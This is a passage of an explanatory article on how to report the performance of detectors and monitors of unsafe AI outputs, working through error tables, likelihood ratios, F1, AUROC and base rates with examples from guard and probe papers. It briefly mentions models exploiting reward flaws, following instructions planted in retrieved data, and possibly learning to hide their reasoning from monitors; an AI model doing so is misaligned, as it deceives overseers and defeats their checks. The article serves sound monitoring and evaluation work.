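# How to report detectors of unsafe AI outputs: single accuracy figures and pooled likelihood ratios

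## What a detector's results look like and how to read them

A detector of unsafe AI outputs is a program that labels what an AI system has written or done as safe or unsafe. Some detectors block a harmful answer before it reaches the user. Others pick out finished agent sessions that a person should review. All of them miss some unsafe outputs and flag some safe ones. Most of the statistics for describing these errors come from medicine, where doctors have long had to work out how likely a disease is after a positive blood test.

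### The kinds of detector

Guard classifiers are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced an early one that classifies both users' prompts and models' responses. There are now many, and *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, compares 18 of them from Nvidia, Alibaba, the research institute Ai2 and others.

An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that takes the monitored model's internal numerical states as input instead of its text. The model computes those states anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Those probes, like several of the guards below, judge prompts and not outputs, but the same statistics describe them.

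The remaining kind is a general-purpose AI model instructed to review another model's outputs, written reasoning or record of actions. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that checks coding agents' tool use and reasoning after each session and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), models that exploit a flaw in their reward or follow a planted instruction often state this in their reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning may catch cases that one limited to actions would miss. The paper also warns that future training could push models to hide their reasoning.

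### From a score to a flag

Most detectors first compute a score and then compare it with a threshold. A score above the threshold produces a flag, the detector's positive result, and a score below it produces a clean result. For example, Granite Guardian is a guard model that answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a text is risky. The software adds up the probabilities of the likely first words that contain "yes", does the same for "no", and derives a risk score from the two sums (*Granite Guardian*, 2024).

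Some detectors give a verdict without a score. Kramár and colleagues use a prompted language model that returns its verdict directly, with no threshold to set, and *ProbGuard* (2026) describes existing guardrails as typically mapping text to a discrete label. These detectors often still compute a probability, since a guard that prints "unsafe" has computed how likely that word was, whether or not its developer reports it.

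When a detector uses a threshold, the choice of threshold changes its errors. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a low threshold of 0.03 makes a prompt filter block more prompts and may raise more false alarms, while a high threshold of 0.50 reduces false alarms but may let harmful prompts through. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) sets its guard's threshold at 0.43 for experiments and 0.35 for uses where catching more unsafe content matters more. Each threshold produces its own pair of error rates, called an operating point, so results reported at one operating point do not describe another, even for the same model.

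Outsiders cannot always see the thresholds a detector uses. OpenAI's Moderation API returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, plus a "flagged" mark, but *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that the service keeps the thresholds behind the mark internal. Detectors that return labels may also need a cutoff. The guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, so anyone scoring it must decide whether "controversial" counts as a flag. Counting it may raise both the share of unsafe outputs caught and the number of false alarms, and cannot lower either.

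### The two-by-two table

In this invented example, an evaluation tests one detector on a set of 10,000 labelled outputs. The reference labels, which evaluators treat as the truth, mark 100 of the outputs as unsafe. Such labels can come from human raters, an AI judge or a programmed check. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used a programmed check from the benchmark AgentDojo. The benchmark plants malicious instructions in the data that an agent retrieves, and the label depends on whether the agent carried them out.

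The invented detector flags 90 of the unsafe outputs and 990 of the safe ones.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Clean result | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

All the basic statistics follow from these four cells.

| Statistic | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all outputs that are unsafe | 100 / 10,000 | 1% |
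| Sensitivity (recall, true-positive rate) | Share of unsafe outputs that the detector flags | 90 / 100 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | Share of safe outputs that get a clean result | 8,910 / 9,900 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | Share of safe outputs that the detector flags | 990 / 9,900 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy | Share of all outputs that the detector labels correctly | (90 + 8,910) / 10,000 | 90% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | Share of flagged outputs that are unsafe | 90 / 1,080 | 8.3% |
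| Positive likelihood ratio (LR+) | Sensitivity divided by false-positive rate | 0.90 / 0.10 | 9 |
| Negative likelihood ratio (LR−) | One minus sensitivity, divided by specificity | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.11 |

Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are all 90% here only because the invented detector has the same error rate on safe and unsafe outputs. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common unsafe and safe outputs are, so when 1% of outputs are unsafe, specificity gets 99% of the weight.

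The easiest mistake to make with such a table is to confuse sensitivity with precision. This detector's sensitivity is 90% because it flags 90 of the 100 unsafe outputs, but its precision is only 8.3% because those 90 are among 1,080 flags in total. Doctors make the same mistake. Bossuyt, Davenport and colleagues (2013) trace it to uncertainty about which subgroup a percentage refers to, in *Interpreting results and drawing conclusions*, a draft chapter of the handbook on diagnostic tests from the medical-review organisation Cochrane. They recommend using whole numbers and naming the group. Here, that means saying that of every 100 flags, about 8 fall on unsafe outputs and 92 on safe ones.

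A false-positive rate also means little unless the report names the unit being counted. One row of data might be a single message, or it might be a whole task in which an agent produces dozens of messages, any of which can set off an alarm. Gao calculates that if each safe step has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a safe task of ten steps has a 40% chance of at least one. At the invented detector's rate of 10% per output, that chance rises to 65%. Both figures assume independence, and if the false alarms cluster in the same few tasks, the rate per task is lower.

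### Updating the odds

A likelihood ratio is the rate of a given result among unsafe outputs divided by its rate among safe ones. In the example, flags are nine times as common among unsafe outputs as among safe ones, so the LR+ is 9. Clean results are one ninth as common, so the LR− is 1/9. A ratio of 1 would mean the result carries no information about whether an output is unsafe.

What makes the ratio useful is Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It takes its simplest form in odds. The odds of "unsafe" are the probability that an output is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe, and the rule reads:

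odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

This follows from the counts in the table. The detector flags 100 × 0.90 unsafe outputs and 9,900 × 0.10 safe ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a flagged output is unsafe, which equal the odds before the flag (100/9,900) times LR+ (0.90/0.10).

For a flag, the steps run as follows.

1. Turn the base rate into odds. A probability of 1% is 0.01 / 0.99, or 1 to 99.
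2. Multiply by LR+. Nine times 1 to 99 is 9 to 99, or 1 to 11.
3. Turn the odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus themselves. Odds of 1 to 11 are a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%.

For a clean result, the starting odds are again 1 to 99. Multiplying by one ninth gives 1 to 891, a probability of 1/892, or 0.11%. Both answers match the table, where 90 of the 1,080 flagged outputs and 10 of the 8,920 clean ones are unsafe.

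The table makes the formula unnecessary until the base rate changes. Suppose the same detector, with the same two likelihood ratios, runs on a test set in which half the outputs are unsafe. The odds before a flag are 1 to 1, and a flag makes them 9 to 1, so precision is 90%. Where one output in a thousand is unsafe, a flag raises the probability to just under 1%. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, a short note for doctors, give this as the reason to prefer likelihood ratios to predictive values, which depend on how common the disease was in the study and rarely carry over to other settings. However, Bossuyt and colleagues point out that sensitivity and specificity, from which likelihood ratios are calculated, shift with the mix and severity of the cases, even though they do not depend mathematically on the base rate. If unsafe outputs are subtler in use than in testing, the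 detector's likelihood ratios will be different in use.

The same rule can be used in reverse to calculate likelihood ratios that a paper leaves out. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tests classifiers on 6,998 pairs of prompt and response, of which 3.56% are harmful. Prompt-Guard-2-86M, a small classifier that saw only the prompts and had no extra training for the task, reached a precision of 0.380 and a recall of 0.446. The base rate corresponds to odds of 0.037 and the precision to odds of 0.613, so a flag multiplied the odds of harm by about 17. Combined with the recall, this gives a false-positive rate of 2.7% and an LR− of about 0.57. A flag from this classifier is therefore fairly strong evidence of harm, but a clean result only lowers the probability of harm from 3.6% to about 2.1%.

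Deeks and Altman repeat a common rule of thumb that a likelihood ratio above 10 or below 0.1 is strong evidence in most circumstances. The invented detector narrowly misses both cutoffs. Bossuyt and colleagues, among others, criticize the rule because rarer conditions require a larger LR+ to change a decision. Production systems can be designed for an LR+ far above 10. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which guard Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks, have thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary user chats. If nearly all of those chats are harmless, the false-positive rate is close to 0.001, and a detector that caught only half the unsafe outputs at that rate would have an LR+ of 500.

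If two detectors, each with an LR+ of 9, both flag an output, applying the rule twice raises the probability in the example from 1% to 8.3% and then to 45%. This is right only if the detectors err independently. If both wrongly flag the same harmless security questions, for example, the second flag raises the probability much less.

Likelihood ratios do not need a threshold. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) covers ratios for a single test value and for a range of values, as well as the usual pair for positive and negative results. Deeks and Altman use the example of smoking history as a sign of obstructive airway disease. Among patients with the disease, 28.4% had smoked at least 40 pack-years (packs a day times years), compared with 1.4% of those without it, a ratio of about 20. For 20 to 40 pack-years the ratio was 1.01, so a history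 in that range barely changed the odds of disease. A single cut-off at 40 would group these patients with people who had never smoked. Score bands would work the same way for AI detectors, so a flag that barely clears the threshold need not have the same likelihood ratio as one that scores 0.99.

### Three summary figures

Papers on detectors often condense all this into one number, and three such numbers come up again and again.

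The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the invented detector it is 2 × 0.083 × 0.90 / 0.983, which is 0.15. F1 does not count the 8,910 safe outputs that the detector correctly cleared. It is often the headline figure for guard classifiers. For example, *GLiGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 87.7 out of 100 for detecting harmful prompts. That figure cannot be compared with the example's 0.15, because F1 changes with the base rate of the test set.

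AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe output scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The two-by-two table fixes only one point on the curve, so the invented detector's AUROC could be anywhere between 0.81 and 0.99. If the detector gave only verdicts, not scores, its AUROC would be exactly 0.90, because it would flag only the unsafe output in 81% of pairs and give both outputs the same verdict in 18%, which count half.

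A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless at a particular threshold. Gao tested a probe on an agent's activations that reached an AUROC of 0.922. At the threshold chosen to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao labels the test as too small because it fell short of the minimum of 40 such cases set in advance, but the gap between how well the probe ranked cases and how many it caught is still clear.

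The diagnostic odds ratio is LR+ divided by LR−. For the example it is 9 / 0.11, or 81, which can also be calculated directly from the table as (90 × 8,910) / (990 × 10). Because the ratio combines both kinds of error into one figure, it doesn't show how often a detector makes each kind. A detector that catches half the unsafe outputs with a false-positive rate of 10% has a diagnostic odds ratio of 9, and so does one that catches 90% with a false-positive rate of 50%, although few people would use them for the same job.

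### Where likelihood ratios came from

These tools reached medicine from engineering. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* traces the ROC curve to radar work before and during the Second World War, when operators had to tell real objects from false blips, and dates its arrival in the health sciences to the early 1970s. The first account of likelihood ratios as a basis for decision rules came from a 1954 symposium on information theory. According to *Fifty years of Shannon information theory*, information theory seems to have entered medical diagnosis with a 1971 paper by Good and Card. Medical writers took up likelihood ratios between 1975 and 1980. A 1975 letter by Fagan included a chart on which a doctor can draw a straight line from the probability of disease before a test, through the likelihood ratio, to the probability after it.

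A diagnostic likelihood ratio is different from the likelihood-ratio test, which readers with some statistics will know. The test fits a simpler model and a richer one that contains it to the same data, compares the highest likelihood each can reach, and gives a p value for rejecting the simpler model. *Interpretation of evidence in data by untrained medical students* contrasts p values and likelihood ratios more generally. A p value is the probability of the observed result, or a more extreme one, if the null hypothesis is true, and the alternative hypothesis hardly enters the calculation. A diagnostic likelihood ratio always compares how probable a result is when the output is unsafe with how probable it is when the output is safe. When the simpler model is wrong, more data tends to increase the test statistic, whereas a larger evaluation of the invented detector would leave its LR+ at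 about 9 and only make the estimate more precise.

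## Choosing the statistics: accuracy, F1, AUROC or likelihood ratios

Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the mix of outputs in the test set. With π for the base rate, the formula is

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

At a base rate of 1%, a detector could stop catching unsafe outputs altogether and lose at most one percentage point of accuracy.

### Why accuracy fails when unsafe outputs are rare

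A program that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so at a base rate of 1% its accuracy is 99%. The invented detector in the earlier two-by-two table catches 90 of the 100 unsafe outputs, but its accuracy is 90%.

A detector is more accurate than the program that never flags only if it flags more unsafe outputs than safe ones, because each unsafe output it flags corrects one of the program's errors and each safe output it flags adds a new one. Its precision must therefore exceed 50%. Many useful detectors have lower precision than that when unsafe outputs are rare, so they score lower on accuracy than the program.

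Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, reanalysed a benchmark in which 18 language models screened titles and abstracts for medical literature reviews. In one review, 172 of about 4,500 articles were relevant. The model gemma:7b rejected every article and still had an accuracy of 96.17%. Another model, llama3.1:8b, found 82 of the relevant articles but also accepted 281 irrelevant ones, which lowered its accuracy to 91.80%. Choosing between the two by accuracy would therefore have favoured gemma:7b.

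Likelihood ratios calculated from the same counts show the problem. An acceptance by llama3.1:8b multiplied the odds that an article was relevant by about 7, and a rejection multiplied them by 0.56. gemma:7b never accepted anything, so it has no LR+, and its LR− is exactly 1, which means its rejections carried no information.

This example is about literature screening, but the same arithmetic applies to detectors of unsafe AI outputs. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) likewise warns that when most records are safe, a model that predicts risky actions by AI agents can have high accuracy by labeling those records correctly, yet miss much of the risk.

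### Two detectors with the same accuracy

Testing on a balanced set, where half the outputs are unsafe, removes this problem, since a program that never flags then scores only 50%. But accuracy on a balanced set still doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes. Two more invented detectors, A and B, each have 90% accuracy on such a set. Detector A has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.81, while detector B has a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.99.

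Suppose detectors A and B each check 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe. A flags 1,980 outputs and misses 1 of the unsafe ones. B flags 180 and misses 19.

| Statistic | A, half unsafe | A, 1% unsafe | B, half unsafe | B, 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 81% | 90% | 99% |
| Precision | 84% | 5% | 99% | 45% |
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
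| Diagnostic odds ratio | 422 | 422 | 422 | 422 |
| LR+ | 5.2 | 5.2 | 81 | 81 |
| LR− | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Detector A is suitable as a first filter. A clean result lowers the probability that an output is unsafe from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8,000, so an operator could let those outputs through and run a second, more careful check on the flagged ones. It would be a poor choice for blocking answers automatically, because 19 of every 20 outputs it flags are safe.

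Detector B suits jobs where a flag triggers a disruptive action, such as refusing a user or stopping an agent halfway through a task. Its flags raise the probability that an output is unsafe from 1% to 45%. Its clean results are weaker evidence, and an operator who relied on them alone would let through 19 of the 100 unsafe outputs.

The likelihood ratios separate these two jobs and stay the same when the base rate changes. None of the other rows does both.

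### What the other statistics show and hide

**Precision** is the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe, which is what a person reviewing flags most wants to know. It doesn't account for unsafe outputs the detector missed, so a detector that flags only one output in a million has a precision of 100% if that output is unsafe. As the table shows, precision measured on a balanced test set is nearly always too high for a setting where unsafe outputs are rare.

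**F1** also counts misses, but it too shifts with the base rate. In the table, A's F1 is slightly higher than B's on the balanced set and far lower at 1%. Adding safe examples to the test set can therefore change which detector leads an F1 leaderboard, even though the detectors haven't changed.

F1 also has a baseline that changes with the base rate. A program that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). That is 0.667 on a balanced set, which could be mistaken for mediocre skill, and 0.02 at a base rate of 1%.

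Madeyski and colleagues prefer the **Matthews correlation coefficient**, the correlation between the detector's labels and the reference labels. It runs from −1 to 1, with values near 0 for guessing. They describe it as unbiased on imbalanced data, and it doesn't reward a model for rejecting everything. But it still depends on the base rate. Detector A's coefficient falls from 0.81 to 0.20 when the base rate changes.

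The coefficient also treats misses and false alarms alike. In the screening benchmark, llama3.1:8b and another model both scored 0.29, although llama3.1:8b missed 52% of the relevant studies and the other model missed 73%. Madeyski and colleagues therefore propose a weighted version that counts a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. In a software-engineering dataset of 9,695 articles, the model with the best accuracy missed 63.3% of the relevant articles, the model with the best unweighted coefficient missed 43.9%, and the model with the best weighted coefficient missed 5.8%. The weight of ten is a judgment about how much worse a miss is, however, and a reader who disagrees with it has to recalculate from the counts.

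**AUROC** does not change with the base rate and needs no threshold, so it is useful while a developer is still comparing ways to compute a score. But it averages over the whole curve, including thresholds with so many false alarms that nobody would use them. If A and B return only verdicts, both have an AUROC of 0.90, even though they could be one model at two thresholds.

AUROC is a poor guide to how far a flag can be trusted in use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions are attacks. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes activation probes with AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.97. At thresholds set on reference data, the probes caught 87% to 97% of the unsafe requests and wrongly blocked 13% to 26% of the safe ones. Even pairing the best figures,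 97% and 13%, gives an LR+ of only 7.5.

**Sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate** deals with this by measuring performance at one demanding point on the curve. Like AUROC, it does not depend on the base rate, and it can reverse a conclusion based on accuracy. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers that reason in writing before giving a verdict with classifiers that answer directly. Reasoning tended to raise accuracy across the models, but at a 1% false-positive rate, a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of the unsafe texts when it answered directly and only 13.8% when it reasoned first.

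Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's estimated probabilities, which cluster near 0 and 1 after reasoning, even on texts it gets wrong. In one example, it first gave a safe text a 9% probability of being unsafe, then 99% by the end of its reasoning. If wrong flags are as confident as right ones, raising the threshold removes both. On XSTest, one of the test sets, the reasoning classifier caught 97.4% of the unsafe responses at its default threshold, with a false-positive rate of 17.9%. At a threshold strict enough to reduce that rate to 1%, it caught none.

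Likelihood ratios measure how much a result changes the odds that a text is unsafe, which the sensitivity figures leave implicit. At a 1% false-positive rate, the LR+ is about 40 for the direct answers and 14 for the reasoned ones, so a flag from either version is fairly strong evidence. The LR− values are about 0.61 and 0.87, so a clean result lowers the odds by only about 39% and 13%, respectively.

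This statistic has two limitations. First, a 1% false-positive rate may still be far too high. If one output in a thousand is unsafe, even a detector that catches every unsafe output has a precision of only 9% at that rate. Second, an operator has to fix the threshold in advance, and the false-positive rate in use may not match the target. In one of Gao's tests, a threshold meant to give a 10% false-positive rate gave 11.4%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines what happens when developers update the monitored model but leave the probe and its threshold unchanged. It reports the actual false-positive rate divided by the target, separately from AUROC, which uses no threshold.

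The **diagnostic odds ratio** does not depend on the base rate, but it is the same for A and B, so it doesn't help in choosing between a first filter and an automatic block.

### What guard and probe papers report

Most of the recent papers on guards and probes discussed here use F1, often as the main figure. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with nine guard models on five sets of prompts, and reports an F1 for each set and the average of the five. Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard-7B both average 85.6, but Qwen3Guard-8B scores 98.6 on one set and 68.6 on another. The second set could have harder prompts, fewer harmful ones, or both. F1 can't separate these explanations, and averaging across sets makes them even harder to separate.

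*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) also leads with F1, at 99.1, 82.7 and 83.5 on three datasets, but adds precision and recall. Calculating likelihood ratios from these also requires the share of harmful items in each test set, which the paper does not report. On BeaverTails, one of the three datasets, the probe's precision was 0.841, which corresponds to an LR+ of 5.3 if half the test items were harmful and 12 if 30% were.

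Adding accuracy would have filled the gap. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) adopts accuracy, precision, recall and F1 as its four measures. The first three together determine the base rate of the test set:

π = (1 − accuracy) / [recall × (1 − precision) / precision + 1 − recall]

The numerator is the share of outputs that the detector gets wrong. The bracket is the number of errors per unsafe output, with false alarms first and misses second. For the detector in the earlier two-by-two table, the accuracy is 0.90, the precision 1/12 and the recall 0.90. The bracket is therefore 9.9 + 0.1 = 10, and the base rate is 0.1 / 10, which is the correct 1%. The earlier calculation can then use this base rate to get LR+ from precision. The method is sensitive to rounding, so it works best when the paper gives three or more digits.

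Likelihood ratios are much easier to calculate from other papers. *DreamGuard* (2026), on a guard for AI agents, reports the share of unsafe task records in which the guard stepped in at least once (the Safety Rate) and the same share for safe records. Dividing the first by the second gives an LR+ for whole tasks. *TRACE* reports false-positive and false-negative rates alongside F1 for its guard models, so both likelihood ratios can be calculated directly. *The Entanglement Wall* gives the counts of true and false positives and negatives at stated thresholds, with exact confidence intervals for the rates.

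A reader can calculate likelihood ratios from any paper that gives both error rates at a named threshold, or the counts behind them, even if the paper doesn't mention likelihood ratios. Studies of language models for literature screening often omit this information. Of the 29 papers that Madeyski and colleagues reviewed, seven gave complete counts and four more gave enough to reconstruct them. At least one reported likelihood ratios directly.

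### The likelihood ratio needed for a target precision

Bayes' rule can also run backwards, from the precision that an operator wants to the detector needed to reach it. The odds that a flagged output is unsafe are precision / (1 − precision). They must equal the odds before the flag, π / (1 − π), multiplied by LR+. Solving for LR+ gives

required LR+ = [precision / (1 − precision)] × [(1 − π) / π]

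*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) proves this bound and tabulates its values. The paper is about tools that American courts use to judge whether a defendant will commit a violent offence if released before trial. The formula does not depend on what the tool predicts, so the same figures hold for AI detectors.

| Target precision | LR+ at a 1% base rate | LR+ at 2% | LR+ at 3% | LR+ at 5% | LR+ at 10% |
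|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33 | 16.3 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 99 | 49 | 32.3 | 19 | 9.0 |
| 75% | 297 | 147 | 97 | 57 | 27 |
| 90% | 891 | 441 | 291 | 171 | 81 |

At a base rate of 1%, a detector needs an LR+ of 99 for half of its flags to be correct. Detector B's LR+ of 81 falls just short of that. At a base rate of 0.1%, the required LR+ rises to 999.

Sensitivity cannot exceed 1, so LR+ cannot exceed 1 divided by the false-positive rate. An LR+ of 99 therefore needs a false-positive rate of about 1% or lower even if the detector catches every unsafe output, and about 0.5% or lower if it catches half. When unsafe outputs are rare, most of the possible improvement in precision comes from reducing false alarms. Raising sensitivity from 50% to 100% only doubles LR+, while lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% at the same sensitivity multiplies it by ten.

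Developers often recalibrate a detector so that, for example, 80% of outputs with a score of 0.8 are unsafe. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it does not improve the likelihood ratios available to the operator. Pollanen shows that any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves those ratios unchanged, because each threshold on the old scale has a counterpart on the new one that flags exactly the same outputs.

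50% precision may not be the right target. Pollanen chose it by analogy with the legal standard of "more likely than not", which makes sense when a flag may put a person in jail. The stakes of a flag on an AI output vary much more. If the flag only sends a session to a reviewer, the useful figure is 1 divided by precision, the average number of flags the reviewer checks for each unsafe output found. That is 20 for detector A and about 2 for B, and either could be acceptable if reviews take little effort and misses are serious.

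### PreAct-Bench and the choice of a base rate

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) is one of the few AI benchmarks that adjust precision to an assumed base rate. It contains 1,000 paired records of an agent's steps, some leading to an unethical act and some not. A monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict how the record ends.

The main metric is F1, and the results show the baseline problem described above. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B without reasoning, scored 0.667 in each of the five subject areas. A detector that flagged every record in a balanced set would get the same score, which is higher than GPT-4o's average of 0.613.

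To be more realistic, the benchmark also calculates precision from each monitor's sensitivity and specificity, replacing the test set's base rate with an assumed 8% of records being unethical. The 8% comes from earlier collections of real chats with AI systems, where about that share of users' queries were malicious. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that how often users ask for something harmful is not the same as how often models misbehave, but uses the figure as the closest available stand-in.

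| Monitor | Share of unethical records missed | Precision at an 8% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no reasoning | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31.8% | 44.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62.1% | 89.6% |

*PreAct-Bench* calls a monitor informative if it misses no more than 25% of the unethical records and reaches a precision of at least 70%. None of these five does. GPT-5-mini met both conditions in two of the five subject areas, academia and law, but it also generated the records, so its results are not a fair comparison.

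Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are real detectors that differ as A and B do. Gemma has the higher average F1, 0.839 against 0.796, and misses about half as many unethical records as Qwen. But at a base rate of 8%, about two thirds of Gemma's flags would be wrong, compared with about one in nine of Qwen's.

The weak point of this analysis is the 8% prevalence, but likelihood ratios let readers substitute their own estimate. Treating the published figures as if each came from a single test gives an LR+ of about 6 for Gemma and 95 for Qwen. These values are rough because the results cover five subject areas with different error rates. At a prevalence of 1%, they give a precision of about 6% for Gemma and 49% for Qwen. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100%, meaning that it raised no false alarms in the test, which would make its LR+ infinite. That estimate is unreliable because a detector can easily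 raise no false alarms by chance on a limited number of safe records.

### Objections to likelihood ratios

The most practical objection to likelihood ratios is that they come in pairs, so they don't give the single ranking a leaderboard requires. Detector A has the better LR− and detector B the better LR+, so choosing between them means deciding how to weigh two kinds of error. Ranking by any single figure also involves that decision, but usually leaves it unstated. With F1, for example, whether A or B ranks higher depends on the base rate. A developer who has already decided what the detector is for can rank candidates by sensitivity at the highest false-positive rate acceptable for that use.

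A more serious objection is that likelihood ratios don't show how many alerts a detector raises. Suppose detector C has a sensitivity of 0.081 and a false-positive rate of 0.001. Its LR+ is 81, the same as B's. Among 10,000 outputs with 100 unsafe ones, B raises 180 flags and C raises 18, and C misses about 92 of the unsafe outputs. Reporting only LR+ would make the two detectors look equally good. The difference shows up in LR−, which is 0.92 for C and 0.19 for B.

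In fact the two ratios together contain both error rates, provided that they differ from 1:

false-positive rate = (1 − LR−) / (LR+ − LR−)

The false positive rate is (1 − LR−) / (LR+ − LR−), and multiplying it by LR+ gives the sensitivity. For B, the false positive rate is (1 − 0.192) / (81 − 0.192), or 0.01, and the sensitivity is 0.01 × 81, or 0.81. Few readers will do this algebra, and rounding can make the answer inaccurate, so it is better to print sensitivity and specificity beside the ratios. Readers can then find the expected number of flags by multiplying the number of unsafe outputs by the sensitivity and the number of safe outputs by one minus the specificity, then adding the two.

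Likelihood ratios also don't show how much harm each kind of error does. At a base rate of 1%, choosing A over B avoids 18 misses per 10,000 outputs and adds 1,782 false alarms, so A is the better choice only if one miss does more harm than 99 false alarms. Madeyski and colleagues' weighted coefficient at least requires an explicit weight, but the operator should be the one to set it. A guard on a homework helper and a monitor on an agent with access to a power company's network could have identical error rates, yet their errors could do very different amounts of harm. Publishing the error rates lets each user apply their own weights.

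Intervening on a flagged output is worthwhile when the odds that it is unsafe, multiplied by the harm that intervening would prevent, exceed the harm caused by intervening on a safe output. Likelihood ratios are useful here because the odds after a flag are the base-rate odds multiplied by the LR+.

Another objection is that many readers find odds hard to use. Percentages are more familiar, and an LR− of 0.19 means little to someone new to the term. This is a good reason not to report likelihood ratios alone. A sentence such as "of every 10,000 outputs, the detector flags 180, of which 81 are unsafe, and misses 19 unsafe ones" gives the same information without odds. These counts hold only for the stated base rate, so readers who need to change it should also have the ratios.

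The best reason to report likelihood ratios, even though sensitivity and specificity already contain the same information, is that percentages close to 100 conceal large differences. Specificities of 99% and 99.9% look almost the same, but at a sensitivity of 0.81 they give an LR+ of 81 and 810. At a base rate of 1%, the corresponding precisions are 45% and 89%. Sensitivities of 99% and 99.9% also look similar, but a detector with the lower sensitivity misses about ten times as many unsafe outputs.

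Finally, likelihood ratios depend on the threshold. Gao tested a monitor that combines an agent's activations with observable signals on 762 requests unlike those used to develop it. With a false-alarm budget of 5%, it caught 70.7% of the unsafe cases and had an actual false-positive rate of 2.1%, which gives an LR+ of 34 and an LR− of 0.30. With a budget of 10%, the LR+ fell to 11 while the LR− only improved to 0.24. Because Gao gives the error rates for both budgets, a reader can see that the looser one produced many more false alarms and made a negative result only slightly more reassuring. The LR+ of 34 is therefore incomplete without its threshold, and the same is true of accuracy, precision and F1. AUROC doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, but it also doesn't describe performance at any threshold an operator might use.

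This dependence also means that a mistake about the threshold can greatly distort the reported result. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked the published results of guards that work by text similarity. The public code had estimated error rates at a threshold of 0.5 by drawing a straight line between neighbouring points on the ROC curve, instead of counting how many cases scored above 0.5. For one classifier, this gave a false-positive rate of 0.50, while the direct count was 23 out of 1,500, or 0.015, with 1,491 of 1,495 positive cases caught. With a false-positive rate of 0.50, LR+ cannot exceed 2, but the counts give 65. Direct counting changed the false-positive rate in 19 of the 21 configurations. The recheck found the error because the individual scores were still available to recount.

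## Estimating likelihood ratios when unsafe outputs are rare

Even when the threshold is stated correctly, a detector's likelihood ratios are estimates from a limited number of outputs. Their uncertainty depends mostly on the smallest counts in the two-by-two table. When unsafe outputs are rare, the smallest count is usually the number of misses, so LR− is harder to estimate than LR+.

### Intervals for the two ratios

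A likelihood ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so statisticians calculate its confidence interval on a logarithmic scale. Write TP and FN for the unsafe outputs that the detector flagged and missed, FP and TN for the safe outputs that it flagged and cleared, and U and S for the total numbers of unsafe and safe outputs. The textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* gives the standard errors, in natural logarithms, as

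se(log LR+) = √(1/TP − 1/U + 1/FP − 1/S)

se(log LR−) = √(1/FN − 1/U + 1/TN − 1/S)

An error factor is e raised to the power of 1.96 times the standard error. The 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by this factor to the estimate multiplied by it. The results below are for the invented detector, which flagged 90 of 100 unsafe outputs and 990 of 9,900 safe ones.

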